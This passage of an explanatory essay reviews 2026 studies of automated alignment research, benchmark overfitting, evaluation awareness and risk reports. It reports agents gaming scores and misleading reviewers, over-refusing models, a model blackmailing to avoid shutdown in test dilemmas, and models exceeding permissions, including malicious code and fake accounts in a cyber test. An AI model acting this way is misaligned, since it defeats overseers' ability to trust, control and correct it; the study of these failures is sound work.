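| Near the bottom of the leaderboard | 8.1 | 7.8 |
| A tenth of the way up | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| About halfway up | 5.4 | 2.5 |
| Winner | 5.7 | 2.1 |

Moving from the bottom of the leaderboard to the middle brought large gains, but going from there to the top brought almost none. One explanation is that, past the middle, higher benchmark scores no longer reflected better behavior in an audit. Another is that these small models could not get much safer with half an hour of training. Four methods per failure are too few to tell which explanation is right. The winner for deception still got a poor rating, and the method near the bottom made deception worse despite its positive benchmark score.

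The agents also had to preserve the model's general ability. The evaluator rejected a method only if the 95% confidence interval for its score on knowledge, arithmetic or instruction-following was entirely below the untrained model's interval. With 200 or 300 questions per test, a method could lose about 11 points and still pass. Instruction-following scores fell for all ten failures, and five of them lost between 9.5 and 12 points. As Chen and colleagues say, passing this check rules out a collapse but does not show that ability is unchanged.

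### Optimizing one benchmark

Using several benchmarks instead of one made a clear difference. When a team of agents optimized a single prompt-injection benchmark, its best method closed 70.9% of the gap there. On two other prompt-injection benchmarks, it closed 2.0% and −11.9%, where the negative figure means the model got worse.

Chen and colleagues then gave three teams one jailbreak benchmark each. The median agent's best method closed 69%, 24% and 79% of the gap on the three benchmarks. When the researchers tested each team's winner on three benchmarks the team had not used, the average change was close to zero for all three. The agents had learned to do well on one set of questions, but anyone who saw only those scores would have thought they had made a model much harder to jailbreak.

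A model could also score well on a single benchmark by refusing everything. The most extreme models complied with only 6% of harmless requests, and a separate check was needed to reject these models. On two of the benchmarks, the methods that failed this check scored much higher than those that passed.

### The comparison with 28 researchers

Chen and colleagues paid 28 people to propose methods for the same benchmarks. Each had worked on technical AI safety for at least a year and had written a paper on one of the failures. They had up to eight hours per idea and produced 30 ideas for seven of the ten failures. On all seven, the agents' best method beat the best human idea after the agents had searched for an average of 6.4 hours. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, and a researcher cost $150 an hour.

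The researchers had to submit their ideas without trying them out, whereas the agents could test a method, see its score and revise it. The agents' result is also the best of roughly 150 scored methods, so it benefits from luck. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both passed the ability check and scored above zero, which may reflect the difficulty of choosing training settings without testing them more than the quality of the ideas. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison, and they point out that researchers at leading laboratories might have done better with more time and resources.

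A separate experiment gives more direct evidence on whether the agents needed human ideas. The researchers ran 30 searches that started from a human idea and 30 in which the agents chose their own direction, and the two groups did about equally well. For deception, the best human idea and the best agent method both centered on training the model to give the same answer under pressure as it gives without pressure. The humans and the agents had read much of the same literature, so the similarity is not surprising.

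### Ten failures at once

A method that fixes one failure may worsen another. Chen and colleagues therefore used Petri audits to score ten kinds of harm together in week-long searches on two larger open models, with 32 and 72 billion parameters. They expected the agents to find easy ways to make a model look safe, so they added checks against such shortcuts. For example, a model that produces gibberish would get an excellent rating because the judge would find nothing harmful in its output.

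The check on needless refusals mattered most. In the search on the smaller of the two models, the highest-scoring submission closed 48% of the gap on the combined measure, but it refused harmless requests more often than the original model did. The best submission that passed every check closed 22%. Of the 73 rejected submissions, 69 failed the refusal check. Without that check, the search would have returned a model that was safer partly because it was less helpful. The researchers had foreseen this shortcut, but they could not add checks for shortcuts they had not foreseen.

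A later experiment was closer to how a developer might use such agents. Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early checkpoint (a saved version from partway through training) of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. The checkpoint had received some initial alignment training but not most of what Anthropic normally gives. In about 60 hours, the agent tested more than 50 sets of training examples. The best set had about 2,400 examples and brought the checkpoint's alignment score to 65%, compared with 72% for the released Claude Opus 4.8.

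This result is impressive for so little data, and it is the most relevant one to the plan of having each model help align the next. But 65% is the best score on the same kind of audit that the agent was optimizing, and the audit covered only ten failures, far fewer than Anthropic's full training has to address. Chen and colleagues also did not test whether the improvement would last through extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks, which can change a model's behaviour again.

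### How the agents gamed the scores

Agents in both projects tried to raise their scores without solving the problem. In Wen and colleagues' experiment, some used shortcuts in the data. One ignored the teacher and chose the most common answer to each mathematics problem, which was usually right. Others trained with many random seeds and kept the run that happened to score highest. Agents also worked out which answers were correct by changing individual answers and checking how the scoring service's score changed. On the programming task, they ran the code to see whether it worked, which made both the teacher and the student unnecessary.

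Wen and colleagues had predicted none of this. When they patched the environment, the agents found other ways to cheat. Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was as strict as about ten submissions in hundreds of hours of work. Test questions from a different source did not expose the data shortcuts, because they contained the same patterns. The researchers therefore kept mathematics and code out of the main search. Anthropic says that the team detected and disqualified the gamed entries, and recommends that people inspect both the results and the methods of automated researchers.

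Chen and colleagues used stricter safeguards. Their agents submitted a trained model instead of a list of answers, and the operating system prevented them from reading the hidden benchmark. Each agent had to describe its method in a short paper before training began, and could not change it after seeing the result. A copy of Claude Opus 4.8 compared the paper with the code and rejected methods that broke the rules. The evaluator scored only submissions that had passed this review.

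Some cheating still got through to the search. After the runs, another monitor read the records of all 1,601 methods, including the agents' written reasoning, and Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed the suspicious ones. They flagged 39, or 2.4%. In 26 cases an agent had resubmitted the same method, hoping for a luckier score. In ten it had imitated a benchmark's format in its training data, and in eight it had tried to mislead the reviewer about its plan (some cases involved more than one of these). Only one of the 39 reached the top three on its leaderboard, and it was a lucky rerun of a method that already worked. Chen and colleagues excluded all 39.

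The 2.4% figure includes only the cheating that the monitor found. In Li and colleagues' study of research agents, the best monitor missed more than a quarter of the hacks. If this monitor missed the same share, the true number of cases would be above 50. Chen and colleagues add that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection. A scheming agent would try hard, and would probably not write its plan in its reasoning.

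### Training on cases like the test

An honest researcher can also get a misleading score by training a model on situations that resemble the test. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) studied this with fictional dilemmas in which a model acts as an agent and can reach its goal by doing something seriously wrong. In one, it can blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in an average of 22% of cases across three such dilemmas.

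The researchers first generated thousands of similar dilemmas, kept only the responses in which the model behaved well, and trained on those. Misbehaviour fell to 15%. It fell to about 3% when the responses also explained the ethical reasons for behaving well, and to about 1% with nearly three times as much data. But training on dilemmas like those in the test did not reduce misbehaviour in separate automated audits, which put the model in other kinds of situation.

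A quite different set of examples worked better. In these, a user faces an ethical dilemma and the model gives advice but never has to choose an action itself. Training on 3 million tokens of these examples improved the test result as much as training on about 85 million tokens of the test-like dilemmas, and the model also did better on an older version of the audits. Kutasov and colleagues think the advice examples work because they teach the model why some actions are better than others.

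The two approaches gave almost the same score on the dilemmas, so that score could not show which one had improved the model more generally. Kutasov and colleagues warn that training close to the test may also make misalignment harder to detect while removing little of it. They report that Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model that had trained on test-like dilemmas, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test. In situations far from its training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 and the Claude 4.6 models.

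An automated researcher with a rule against copying benchmark questions could still end up in this position unintentionally. Its search favours whatever raises the score, and examples that resemble the test often do that most easily. Chen and colleagues use several dissimilar benchmarks, which makes it harder to raise the score this way. Audits not used in the search can reveal some of the cases that remain.

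### Samples and judges

The check on FunSearch's cap set covers all 130,816 pairs of points. Chen and colleagues' benchmarks have about 200 questions on average, and some may have as few as 25. If a model behaves well in half of all possible cases, its score on 200 random ones will usually fall within 7 percentage points of 50%, which is 14% of the gap to a perfect score. With 25 questions, the uncertainty is nearly 40% of the gap. PGR magnifies errors in a similar way. A one-point error in the student's accuracy changes the PGR by 0.05 when the teacher and the ceiling are 20 points apart, and by 0.2 when they are 5 points apart.

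More questions would shrink these errors, but only for the kind of question on the test. Nobody has a complete list of the situations in which a model might deceive someone, so nobody can draw a random sample of them. In the single-benchmark experiments, a larger sample of the same jailbreaks would have measured the winning methods' scores more precisely, but those methods would still have done little against other jailbreaks.

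The scores also depend on how answers are marked. In Wen and colleagues' main task, a program compares the student's choices with stored answers, many of which are people's opinions about which reply is better. In Chen and colleagues' study, fixed rules score some benchmarks and a language model grades others. Their blog post called the benchmarks objective, but the paper's phrase, "pre-specified benchmarks or evaluations", is more accurate, because a language model may apply fixed grading instructions wrongly.

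Claude models did nearly every job in that study. They proposed the methods, reviewed the code, looked for cheating, played the user in the audits and rated the conversations. If they all tend to miss the same problem, such as replies that are polite but misleading, several layers of checking may fail together. A developer could rely on the result without trusting the agent that wrote the training method, but would have to trust a closely related model to judge it.

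### Models that recognise a test

A language model, unlike a set of points, may notice that a situation looks artificial and behave better than it would in ordinary use. This violates the condition that the verdict depends only on the candidate.

A simple calculation shows how far this could distort a score. Suppose a model misbehaves in a share p of cases when it doesn't realise that it is being tested, and never when it does. If it recognises a share r of the tests, the measured rate of misbehaviour is

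p × (1 − r).

With p at 20% and r at 50%, the measured rate of misbehaviour is 10%. If further training leaves p unchanged but raises r to 90%, the measured rate falls to 2%. The model looks five times safer, although it behaves just as badly when it fails to spot a test. A search that selects for low measured misbehaviour could favour training methods with this effect, even if nobody intended it.

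Chen and colleagues checked for this in their larger searches. A judge looked for signs in the conversation that the model suspected a test, and the evaluator rejected any submission that showed more of them than the untrained model. A model that recognised the test without mentioning it would still pass. The two untrained models showed almost no signs of suspicion, with average ratings of 1.000 and 1.002 on a scale from 1 to 10, but more capable models may recognise the test more often.

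GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November 2026, showed more signs of recognising evaluations than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra. Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) reports this as one of the main findings of OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026). Mowshowitz notes that GPT-6 Astra already recognised many evaluations, sometimes without mentioning it, and expects later models to do so all the time unless OpenAI changes course. A developer who sees more recognition has less reason to assume that good test results will carry over to ordinary use, although recognising a test doesn't prove that a model behaves differently because of it. OpenAI uses the word *metagaming* for any reasoning about feedback or oversight from outside the situation a model is given, and treats whether a model acts better because it knows it is in a test as a narrower question.

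When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it reported a new test of whether a model facing a very hard or impossible task would exceed its permissions. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, GPT-5.6 Sol attacked targets outside its permission 48% of the time without production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra did so 0% of the time. Six days after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI added a clarification that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings, and that readers should consider it together with the findings on evaluation awareness. Much of the fall from 48% to 0% may be a real improvement, but a model that had only become better at spotting the test would produce the same figures, and repeating the same test would not distinguish the two.

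## Whether checked results add up to a judgement that a model is safe

The automated researchers of 2026 improved scores on particular tests, but a developer deciding whether to deploy a model needs a judgement about the whole model. Bowkis and colleagues argue that this judgement can be badly wrong even if no AI agent tries to deceive anyone and every result behind it is correct. Their argument is the main challenge to the third premise, that important alignment research meets the conditions for accepting results from an untrusted producer.

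### From proxies to an overall assessment

Bowkis and colleagues set aside two ways in which automated alignment research could fail. A scheming agent could sabotage it, or people and agents could fail to find a way to align the next model and know that they had failed. They are concerned with a third outcome, in which the research looks convincing but contains mistakes that nobody notices, and people deploy a misaligned model because of it. The argument has five steps:

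1. The research has to produce an overall safety assessment that shows a low risk and is also calibrated. If assessments of this kind give many models a 99% chance of being safe, about 99% of those models should be safe.
2. The evidence has to come from proxies, such as honesty tests or signals from inside the network.
3. Somebody then has to judge how relevant each proxy is, and combine many results whose errors may be related.
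4. People make systematic mistakes at both of these tasks, and so will agents that learn from people's judgements.
5. In most fields, later experience exposes such mistakes. In alignment, it may expose them only after the developer has deployed a dangerous model.

Much depends on step 4, because people judge some fuzzy tasks very well. Hardly anyone could say exactly what makes a picture show a bus, but people recognise buses reliably, so a developer can train a model on their answers. Bowkis and colleagues call a fuzzy task *hard to supervise* if human judgement of it is also systematically flawed. Their evidence comes from the history of science. Most 19th-century physicists believed in the luminiferous aether, a supposed medium for light, although nothing supported it. They gave it up only after an experiment in 1887 and Einstein's special relativity in 1905. Physics recovered because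 its hypotheses are easy to test, but errors have been harder to correct in fields such as psychology.

This history shows that experts can share a mistake for decades. It is weaker evidence about how often safety researchers misjudge a particular test.

Step 5 applies more to future models than to present ones. Bowkis and colleagues acknowledge that misalignment in current models is often easy to catch, because the models tend to state their intentions in their reasoning or deceive people in obvious ways. Developers can still learn from mistakes while the harm is limited, but not if a model is capable enough for its first serious misbehaviour to be irreversible.

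Some work that looks like just running code also requires judgement. In automated red teaming, agents try to make a model misbehave, and somebody has to decide which behaviours to look for, what situation to put the model in and how to interpret what it does. Bowkis and colleagues imagine an agent that saves a test under the name `scheming_test.py`, where the model being tested can see it. A program could count the model's answers without error, but the count would be weak evidence of how the model behaves when it doesn't know it is being tested.

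### Three tests with one blind spot

Suppose a developer has three tests for dangerous models, and each misses 10% of them. If the misses are independent, the chance that a dangerous model passes all three is

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, or 0.1%.

If the tests share one blind spot, the same dangerous models may pass all three. The chance that a dangerous model passes every test is then 10%, the same as with the first test alone.

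This changes the overall assessment by a large factor. Suppose the developer starts with a 10% chance that the model is dangerous, and safe models always pass. After three passes, the chance that the model is dangerous is

(0.1 × 0.001) / (0.1 × 0.001 + 0.9) ≈ 0.01%

with independent tests, and

(0.1 × 0.1) / (0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9) ≈ 1.1%

with a fully shared blind spot. The second risk is about 100 times the first, although the test results are identical.

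A small overlap in what the tests miss is enough to cause most of this problem. In the third column of the table, all the tests miss the same 1% of dangerous models, and their other misses are independent.

| Number of tests | All miss, if independent | All miss, with a shared 1% blind spot | All miss, if every miss is shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 1.1% | 10% |
| 10 | 1 in 10 billion | 1.0% | 10% |

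However many tests the developer adds, the figure in the third column never falls below 1%. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of ten research papers that each provide evidence that the next agent is not scheming. If all ten rely on the same theory of how agents behave, and that theory is wrong, all ten can be misleading. A reviewer who checked the papers one at a time might find nothing wrong with any of them.

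Comparing the results in pairs may not reveal the overlap either. Suppose researchers try the three tests on 1,000 dangerous models, with these results:

- 10 models pass all three tests
- 270 pass exactly one, with 90 for each test
- 720 fail all three.

Each test misses 100 models, or 10%. Any two tests both miss the same 10 models, or 1%, the rate expected if the two were independent. But if all three were independent, all three would miss only one model, and they miss ten.

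To estimate an overlap like this, researchers need to try the tests on dangerous models, some of which they can make by deliberately training models to misbehave. If 1% of dangerous models pass every test, researchers would need about 300 examples for a 95% chance of including even one such model. The examples would also have to resemble models that become dangerous by accident, and someone would have to judge whether they do.

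The overlap can also change suddenly. Bowkis and colleagues mention gradient hacking, in which a model manipulates its own training. Many studies might reasonably assume that current models can't do this. If the next model could, all of those studies would become unreliable at once.

A developer could reduce the problem by relying on a few key studies instead of hundreds. But someone has to choose those studies, and if an AI agent does, the developer has to trust its choice.

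### Claims that one example can settle

FunSearch found a set of 512 points in eight dimensions with no three on a line, which proves that such a set exists. Some alignment findings are also existence claims. For example, an agent might claim that a certain prompt makes a model reveal private data, or that a certain program can get past a monitor. Other people can try the prompt or program, and if it works, the claim is true even if the agent that found it is a schemer.

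A safety claim usually has the opposite form, that the model will never do something or will do it in fewer than one case in a billion. No number of passed tests can prove that the model will never do it, because a single counterexample among the untested cases would refute the claim.

The UK AI Security Institute's test of Claude Mythos 5 in July 2026 shows the difference. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes the task, which was to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The institute had deliberately left internet access on. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the scope of the test and affected real people and organisations. According to the institute, its actions included submitting malicious code to a real software project and creating fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer.

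The records of those nine runs establish that Claude Mythos 5 sometimes behaves this way under such conditions. If all 43 runs had been clean, they would have established much less, because a model that misbehaves in 5% of runs has about an 11% chance of getting through 43 without an incident.

Longer testing helps find common failures but does little to find rare ones. Suppose a model misbehaves once in a million requests. It has about a 99% chance of passing 10,000 tests, so a developer who initially saw a 10% chance that the model had this flaw should still see a 9.9% chance after it passes. If people sent a model with this flaw a million requests a day, it would misbehave about once a day.

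Searching old records has a similar weakness. In July 2026, after searching about 141,000 transcripts, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real systems during cybersecurity evaluations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the search missed a set of transcripts that also involved internet access and contained a fourth incident, from January. The company noticed the omission in August while assembling transcripts to share with METR.

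Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first stage flagged 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. This search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity. It is much stronger evidence than the first search, but the finding of no others still depends on the first stage having flagged the right transcripts and on Claude recognising misconduct by Claude models. People can check the four incidents without relying on either, by examining the record of each one.

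A proof can settle a claim about every case, as it does for some tiny networks and for the software around a model. Nobody has such a proof of a large model's honesty, so its developer has to rely on samples and judgement.

### Supervising fuzzy tasks

Wen and colleagues are more hopeful. They think a general solution to weak-to-strong supervision, the problem their agents worked on, would let researchers work on problems that nobody can score from the outcome. People would supervise a more capable model on a fuzzy task, such as judging how relevant a safety test is, and with a good enough training method the model would become better at the task than its supervisors.

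Whether this can work depends on the kind of mistakes the supervisors make. Suppose they compare 1,000 pairs of studies and choose the less relevant one in 300. If those mistakes are random, a capable student can find the pattern in the other 700 answers and largely ignore the errors. But if the supervisors made them because they always prefer the larger study, even when it tests the wrong thing, the student may learn the same preference and repeat their mistakes.

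Bowkis and colleagues expect systematic errors. The small teacher model in Wen and colleagues' experiment probably made some of these too, so the agents' score of 0.97 is evidence that a student can overcome at least some of them. However, Wen and colleagues observe that their agents' ideas tend to exploit features of the particular data and models the agents were working with. Human errors may not have those features.

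Researchers could test the idea further on tasks that are hard for non-experts to judge but easy for experts. Non-experts would supervise a model on these tasks, and researchers would use the experts' answers to score the result. Bowkis and colleagues propose experiments like this for several methods of supervision. Good results would make the plan more credible, but people would still have to assume that the method works when there are no experts to ask.

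Wen and colleagues add that the bottleneck in alignment research is moving from having and testing ideas to designing evaluations. They want measures on which agents can improve their scores without merely fitting the test. This is closer to the view of Bowkis and colleagues than it first appears, because choosing a measure means judging how well a proxy represents what people care about. Bowkis and colleagues expect agents to start designing the measures as well, and a flaw in one of those measures would affect all the research that tries to improve scores on it.

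People can at least still follow the agents' ideas. Wen and colleagues needed far less time to understand and verify the ideas than they would have needed to think of them. They expect the ideas to become harder to follow if developers reward agents only for outcomes, and suggest also training agents to make their work understandable.

Another proposal is to split a hard judgement into easier ones. Debate does this in the example of the disputed invoices, where the judge only has to check that two subtotals add up to a total. Probabilities are harder to combine. If each of two safety tests has a 10% chance of being wrong, the chance that both are wrong could be anything from 0 to 10%, depending on how their errors are related. Bowkis and colleagues say that existing methods of this type have no good way to deal with related errors.

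One proposal is to have an agent condense a large body of research into a few new studies. A second agent would try to predict the original research's conclusions from those studies, and a program could score its predictions. People would have much less to read and fewer correlations to estimate. But if the original studies all made the same mistake, the condensed version could repeat that mistake and still score well.

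### Letting people choose the benchmarks

Chen and colleagues respond to the argument about undetected errors. They agree that an automated researcher can be dangerous on tasks where human judgement is flawed, but consider their task comparatively safe because a method's success is measured on benchmarks chosen in advance. They propose that people choose or build the benchmarks, agents search for promising methods, and people refine what the agents find.

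This arrangement works well for establishing that a method raises a score, and it keeps the agents from designing their own measure of success. But people still have to decide whether the benchmarks are relevant and what the results show when taken together, which are the two tasks that worry Bowkis and colleagues. Chen and colleagues accept that their evaluations are only proxies for misalignment in real use, and that their results may not extend to research that is hard to supervise.

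The arrangement also works only for failures people already know about. A failure may be new, or may have been too minor in weaker models for anyone to write a benchmark. Chen and colleagues suggest training a model to forecast such failures. Researchers could test it on past models by giving it only the information available at generation N and having it predict what went wrong in generation N + 1. The test is sensible, but there have been few generations to learn from, and the failures that matter most may be unlike any earlier ones.

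They also suggest a tool that would turn a few examples of a newly discovered failure into a realistic evaluation. The tool would shorten the time between finding a failure and being able to train against it, but somebody would still have to find the failure first.

Failures that take a long time to appear are a further difficulty. Training a model with each of the agents' methods took about 30 minutes, so 150 methods took about 75 hours. If a failure appeared only after a model had worked by itself for three days, testing 150 methods one after another would take 450 days. Running the tests in parallel would save time but not computing power. Chen and colleagues worry that alignment will therefore improve more slowly than capability, where feedback usually comes sooner.

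### Whether human research is any better

Human researchers also rely on proxies, share assumptions and misjudge evidence. One could therefore reply that the argument applies to all alignment research, whoever does it. Bowkis and colleagues accept this, but give five reasons to expect mistakes in AI research to be harder to find:

- Training rewards agents for work that people approve of, so the remaining mistakes tend to be ones that people don't notice.
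- Agents make mistakes that a person would be unlikely to make, such as giving away a test in its file name, and reviewers may not look for them.
- Agents may use arguments that people can't follow.
- Copies of one model share the same weights and training data, so they are likely to make the same mistakes.
- Agents produce much more research, which leaves reviewers less time for each study and more possible connections to consider.

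The fourth reason seems especially strong. Nine copies of Claude are more likely than nine human researchers from different universities to agree about whether a test is relevant, whether or not the copies are right. Other people are then less likely to see a disagreement that would alert them to a possible problem.

Automation has some advantages that the list leaves out. Developers can make agents commit to a written method in advance, as Chen and colleagues did. Wen and colleagues point out that agents record all their failed attempts, whereas people usually publish only their successes. Developers can also plant errors in an agent's papers and count how many the reviewers find, as Bowkis and colleagues themselves recommend, though this would measure only how well reviewers catch the errors that somebody thought to plant.

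So automated research might be more reliable than human research in some respects and less reliable in others. That comparison matters to a developer choosing between the two, but it doesn't support the third premise. If people also have trouble combining the evidence, they can't write a program that checks whether an agent has combined it correctly.

The risk assessments AI companies already publish suggest that the difficulty is real. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument, in its February 2026 risk report, that catastrophic risk from its models automating research and development was very low. METR did not think the report adequately supported this conclusion.

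### Anthropic's risk report and METR's review

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, contains a full assessment of the risk that its models will cause catastrophic harm because they are misaligned. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company raised its rating of this risk from "very low" to "low". The assessment rests on eight main claims. The table shows how far an automatic check could help with each of five of these claims.

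| Anthropic's claim | What a checker could settle or measure | What people would still have to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities | Whether a model succeeded at a given task | Whether a model that failed was unable to do it or only unwilling |
| Expected harm from known misalignment is low | Whether a recorded action took place | How often it will happen again, and how much harm it could do |
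| Unknown severe misalignment that affects a model's behaviour generally is very unlikely | Scores on fixed tests | What those scores imply about other situations |
| Safeguards are likely to prevent catastrophe from known misalignment, or from misalignment that appears only in certain contexts | Whether a sandbox blocks a connection, and how many planted attacks a monitor catches | Whether real attacks would resemble the planted ones |
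| Anthropic has considered enough ways in which a catastrophe could happen | Nothing | Whether it has overlooked one |

The third claim in the table shows how evidence has to be combined. Anthropic supports its judgement that such misalignment is "very unlikely" with four narrower claims. Experience with its earlier models and testing of its current ones each suggest that the misalignment is "unlikely". Experiments with deliberately bad training and an examination of how the company trained the current models each suggest that it is "somewhat unlikely".

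Suppose, using invented numbers, that a reader starts with even odds that a model is misaligned in this way, and that any one of the four lines of evidence alone would reduce the chance to 20%. Each then divides the odds by four. If all four are independent, the odds become 1 to 256, a chance of about 0.4%. If they all depend on the same assumption, the chance may still be close to 20%. One such assumption could be that models don't behave better in tests because they recognise them. If that were false, it would affect the results for both earlier and current models. Anthropic's list of the assessment's limitations includes the possibility that its models recognise tests more often than it believes.

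METR's review of this assessment appeared in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) said their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, says the reviewers questioned the methodology but affirmed that the risk is low.

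The conclusion therefore depends most on a claim about what the models can't do, and tests can support that claim only while the models fail them. ai.rud.is reports that Anthropic's best task-based tests of automated research have saturated, meaning that models now score too close to the maximum for the tests to reveal much about the models' limits. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research.

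Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight and based it entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. They assessed the argument without repeating the tests behind it. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A reader with only the public report could have checked every figure in it and still formed too favourable a view. Anthropic had the right to redact the review or block its publication, but it made no redactions and METR did not change its conclusions.

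METR had much wider access for its next project, a study of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so outsiders can't repeat the assessment. Much of that evidence also had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations remained significantly uncertain about what it meant.
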